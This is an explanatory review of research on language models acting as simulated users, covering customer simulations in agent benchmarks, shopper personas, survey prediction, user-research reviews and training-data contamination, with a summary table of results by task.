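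The human baseline has weaknesses too. The participants were acting out instructions and had no purifier to return. GPT-5 screened their conversations for quality, and in a check of 51 conversations it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The baseline may therefore be missing some awkward but genuine conversations.

People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the scoring program marked as failures. They may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record in the database. But the program also marks a conversation as a failure when the agent solves the problem in an unexpected way.

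### An average that hides the errors

*Lost in Simulation* used an older agent, GPT-4o, and only the shop tasks. The agent scored 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did, a difference that could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

The researchers then gave people in four countries 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. The average simulated score was 50 per cent by design. With Americans the agent scored 45.2 per cent, which is fairly close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the tasks it had never completed with simulated customers, the agent succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time, and on those it had completed 60 per cent of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0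 per cent of the time.

Chance explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks. The researchers measured difficulty with five runs, and an agent that normally completes a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Such a task would seem easier on the next attempt with any user. Chance is a less likely explanation for the shortfall at the 60 per cent level.

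The agent's success rate also differed between groups of users, which the average does not show. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though the second group had only 22 participants. A company that tested its agent on only one kind of simulated customer could not tell that the agent served some customers much worse.

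A developer who tests with simulated customers might also try to fix the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They judged that the agent alone was to blame in 49 per cent of the simulated conversations, but in only 24 per cent of those with people. In most of the other conversations with people, the customer had misunderstood something or left something out. An agent could prevent some of these mistakes by asking customers to confirm their requests, but a developer who sees mainly the agent's own errors has less reason to add that step.

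### Shoppers who give in

A simulated shopper needs to keep to its requirements while a salesperson argues against them. In *Models are Worse at Persona-Following than You Think* (Pruksachatkun, Wu and Xiong, 2025), a small Mistral model simulated people buying laptops. In 65 per cent of 40 conversations, it made at least one critical error, such as failing to mention what the shopper wanted, showing too much or too little knowledge of laptops, showing the wrong personality or making the wrong decision. The 65 per cent is a rough figure because language models graded the conversations, and their grades matched people's well on decisions but only moderately on personality.

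A larger study the following year, *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on the shopper's decision whether to buy, which is easier to check. It used 360 simulated shoppers with preferences and "dealbreakers", and a catalogue of 468 products. A decision was correct if the shopper bought a recommended product that met the requirements, or left without buying when the salesperson had recommended no such product. GPT-5.6 Sol decided correctly in 73.1 per cent of conversations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 72.3 per cent, but GPT-5.6's published scores for the five product categories average only 70.4, so the two models are best treated as level. Smaller open models scored between 42 and 52 per cent. They often accepted a product that broke a stated condition, and could also reject a suitable one because of the salesperson's tone.

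The study measures whether a model obeys its persona, which *UserProxyBench* also separates from whether it behaves like a person. The study didn't have people play the same shoppers, and real customers also buy things they had meant to avoid, so a score of 73 per cent doesn't mean that 27 per cent of the decisions were unrealistic.

Making a model write more like a person can make its decisions less accurate. When Pruksachatkun and colleagues told the models to write more like people, Gemma 3 revealed fewer of its requirements at the start, but its correct decisions fell from 42 to 25 per cent. GLM-4.6V's fell from 52 to 39 per cent, while Qwen3's hardly changed. Training worked better. After training on women's clothing, Gemma 3 decided correctly in 65 per cent of conversations about the other four kinds of product, up from about 34 per cent, though it still wrote nothing like a human shopper.

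### Totals, customer groups and single people

Forecasting how a population will answer a survey is an easier test for a simulation than having to act. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10 questions from an American survey and 16 from a survey of 63 countries. Given each respondent's demographic details, the models reproduced the overall distributions of answers reasonably well.

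Chen and colleagues compared the models' individual predictions with those of a lookup table, which predicts that each person will give the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the best models only matched the table's accuracy. On the international questions, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method they tried.

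The table uses other people's real answers to the same question, which a company asking something new won't have. But the comparison shows that the models added no information beyond demographics, and a company with past answers can predict better by tabulating them in a spreadsheet than by using the models.

Chen and colleagues also looked at a common business decision, choosing which group of customers to target. The models exaggerated the differences between groups by a factor of two to four, and a team relying on them would have chosen the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases.

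The survey platform Prolific compared simulated respondents with 996 Americans, giving the model anything from no information to full interview transcripts. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, Prolific concluded that simulation suits exploratory research but can't replace measurement. Prolific supplies human participants, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

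### Two reviews of the evidence

In *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, written for the user research company MeasuringU, Lewis and Sauro counted 9 encouraging and 14 discouraging findings across 12 peer-reviewed papers. The totals mean little by themselves, since one paper could supply several findings and minor ones count as much as major ones. The breakdown is more useful because it separates results by what was tested. Four findings on whether simulated answers rose and fell with human ones were encouraging and one was discouraging, while all three findings on whether simulated answers varied as much as human ones were discouraging.

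Only one of the 12 papers was about user research, and it studied interviews. Kapania and colleagues asked 19 researchers to repeat one of their own projects with GPT-4-Turbo in place of the participants. The researchers were surprised at first by how similar the model's stories were to the participants', but after several more questions they found that the answers lacked depth and context. Most of the papers used models from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

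*Synthetic Participants Generated by Large Language Models* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) covers far more ground, with 182 studies, though its authors are the UXtweak researchers again. It sorts the problems into four kinds:

- **Cognitive misalignment:** the model doesn't arrive at its answer as a person would. GPT could describe two designs correctly and then base its preference on a button they shared.
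- **Distortion:** the answers differ from human ones in a systematic way, for example by varying too little.
- **Misleading believability:** the answers seem more human than they are accurate.
- **Overfitting and contamination:** the model repeats data from its training.

According to the review, better prompts, newer models and more elaborate simulations have brought only modest improvements. The problems overlap, and contamination is especially troublesome because it can hide the others.

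### When a replication looks like a prediction

*Contamination* means that the answers to a test were in the model's training text. Suppose a bank's published survey found last year that 62 per cent of customers trusted their branch, and this year's finds 63 per cent. A model that repeats last year's figure from its training text will be wrong by only one point. The bank may conclude that the model can predict its customers' answers, when it has only repeated an old figure. The bank would most need a forecast after a scandal, but if one reduced trust to 40 per cent, the same model would be wrong by 22 points.

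Lewis and Sauro describe a possible example. The consulting firm EY had the company Aaru simulate its survey of 3,600 wealthy people. The simulation took a day instead of six months, and EY reported strong agreement with the original results. Constantine Papas, who writes about user research, objected that the models had already learned from this data. The agreement doesn't show whether he is right, because the models could have matched the survey either by predicting people's answers or by reproducing answers they had learned.

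New questions test simulated users better than familiar ones. In a study by Sanders and colleagues, summarised in Kuric and colleagues' click study, simulated answers closely followed real ones on topics that past surveys had covered, but not on the war in Ukraine, which was new to the polls. A model can also recognise a famous experiment, as the digital twins may have done with the default effect. In another study, a model was asked about the finding that people match the nonsense word "kiki" to a spiky shape and "bouba" to a round one, and its answer named the effect.

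Researchers can guard against contamination by testing the model on unpublished results or results that appeared after its training ended, and by checking whether it does better than repeating the last known figure. The UXtweak tests came from companies' confidential projects, so their results are unlikely to have been in GPT's training data. This may be one reason GPT did worse on them than in replications of famous surveys.

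Contamination can affect agent tests too. τ-bench has been public since June 2024, so a newer model playing the customer may have been trained on its tasks. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o for their main comparison because it came out a month before the benchmark. The agent scored higher when Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, but they couldn't tell whether this was because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable or because it had been trained on the tasks.

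Lewis and Sauro still see a use for models that repeat what they have learned. If a company has asked similar customers the same question many times and the answer is stable, a model is a convenient way to look it up, although the company can't easily trace the answer to a particular survey.

### Results by task and model

The same simulation method can be useful for one task and useless for another, so the comparisons are easier to judge by task.

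| Task | Compared with | Result | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding interface faults | Experts' findings | 91% of reported faults matched, after checking | Not named |
| Picking the favourite design | Real votes | Right in 53–65% of tasks | GPT-5.2 |
| Forecasting group totals | Two large surveys | Reasonably close | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Predicting one person from demographics | A lookup table | No better, and often worse | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
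| Scoring an AI agent | People playing the customer | Up to 14 points too high | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Keeping to a shopper's requirements | The persona itself | Right in 72–73% of conversations | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 |

Simulated users do best at finding faults, partly because this task depends least on the persona. An unlabelled icon is a fault for any user. Which design people prefer depends on the audience, and an individual's answer depends on facts about that person that the prompt may not contain.

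Newer models should help most when the task is to follow written instructions. The shopping study is consistent with this, since the large models did much better than the small ones. In Chen and colleagues' surveys, however, the more capable models relied on demographics at least as heavily as the smallest one. In τ-bench, more capable GPT models tended to resemble people more closely, but this wasn't reliably true of other companies' models.

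None of these comparisons included the models of autumn 2026. Bang and colleagues did include GPT-6.1-Sol in their survey simulations, and its answers were further from people's than those of two other models, but survey results are weak evidence of whether it would notice an unlabelled icon. A company can check a new model against its own unpublished design tests from last year by counting how often the model picks the design that customers chose.
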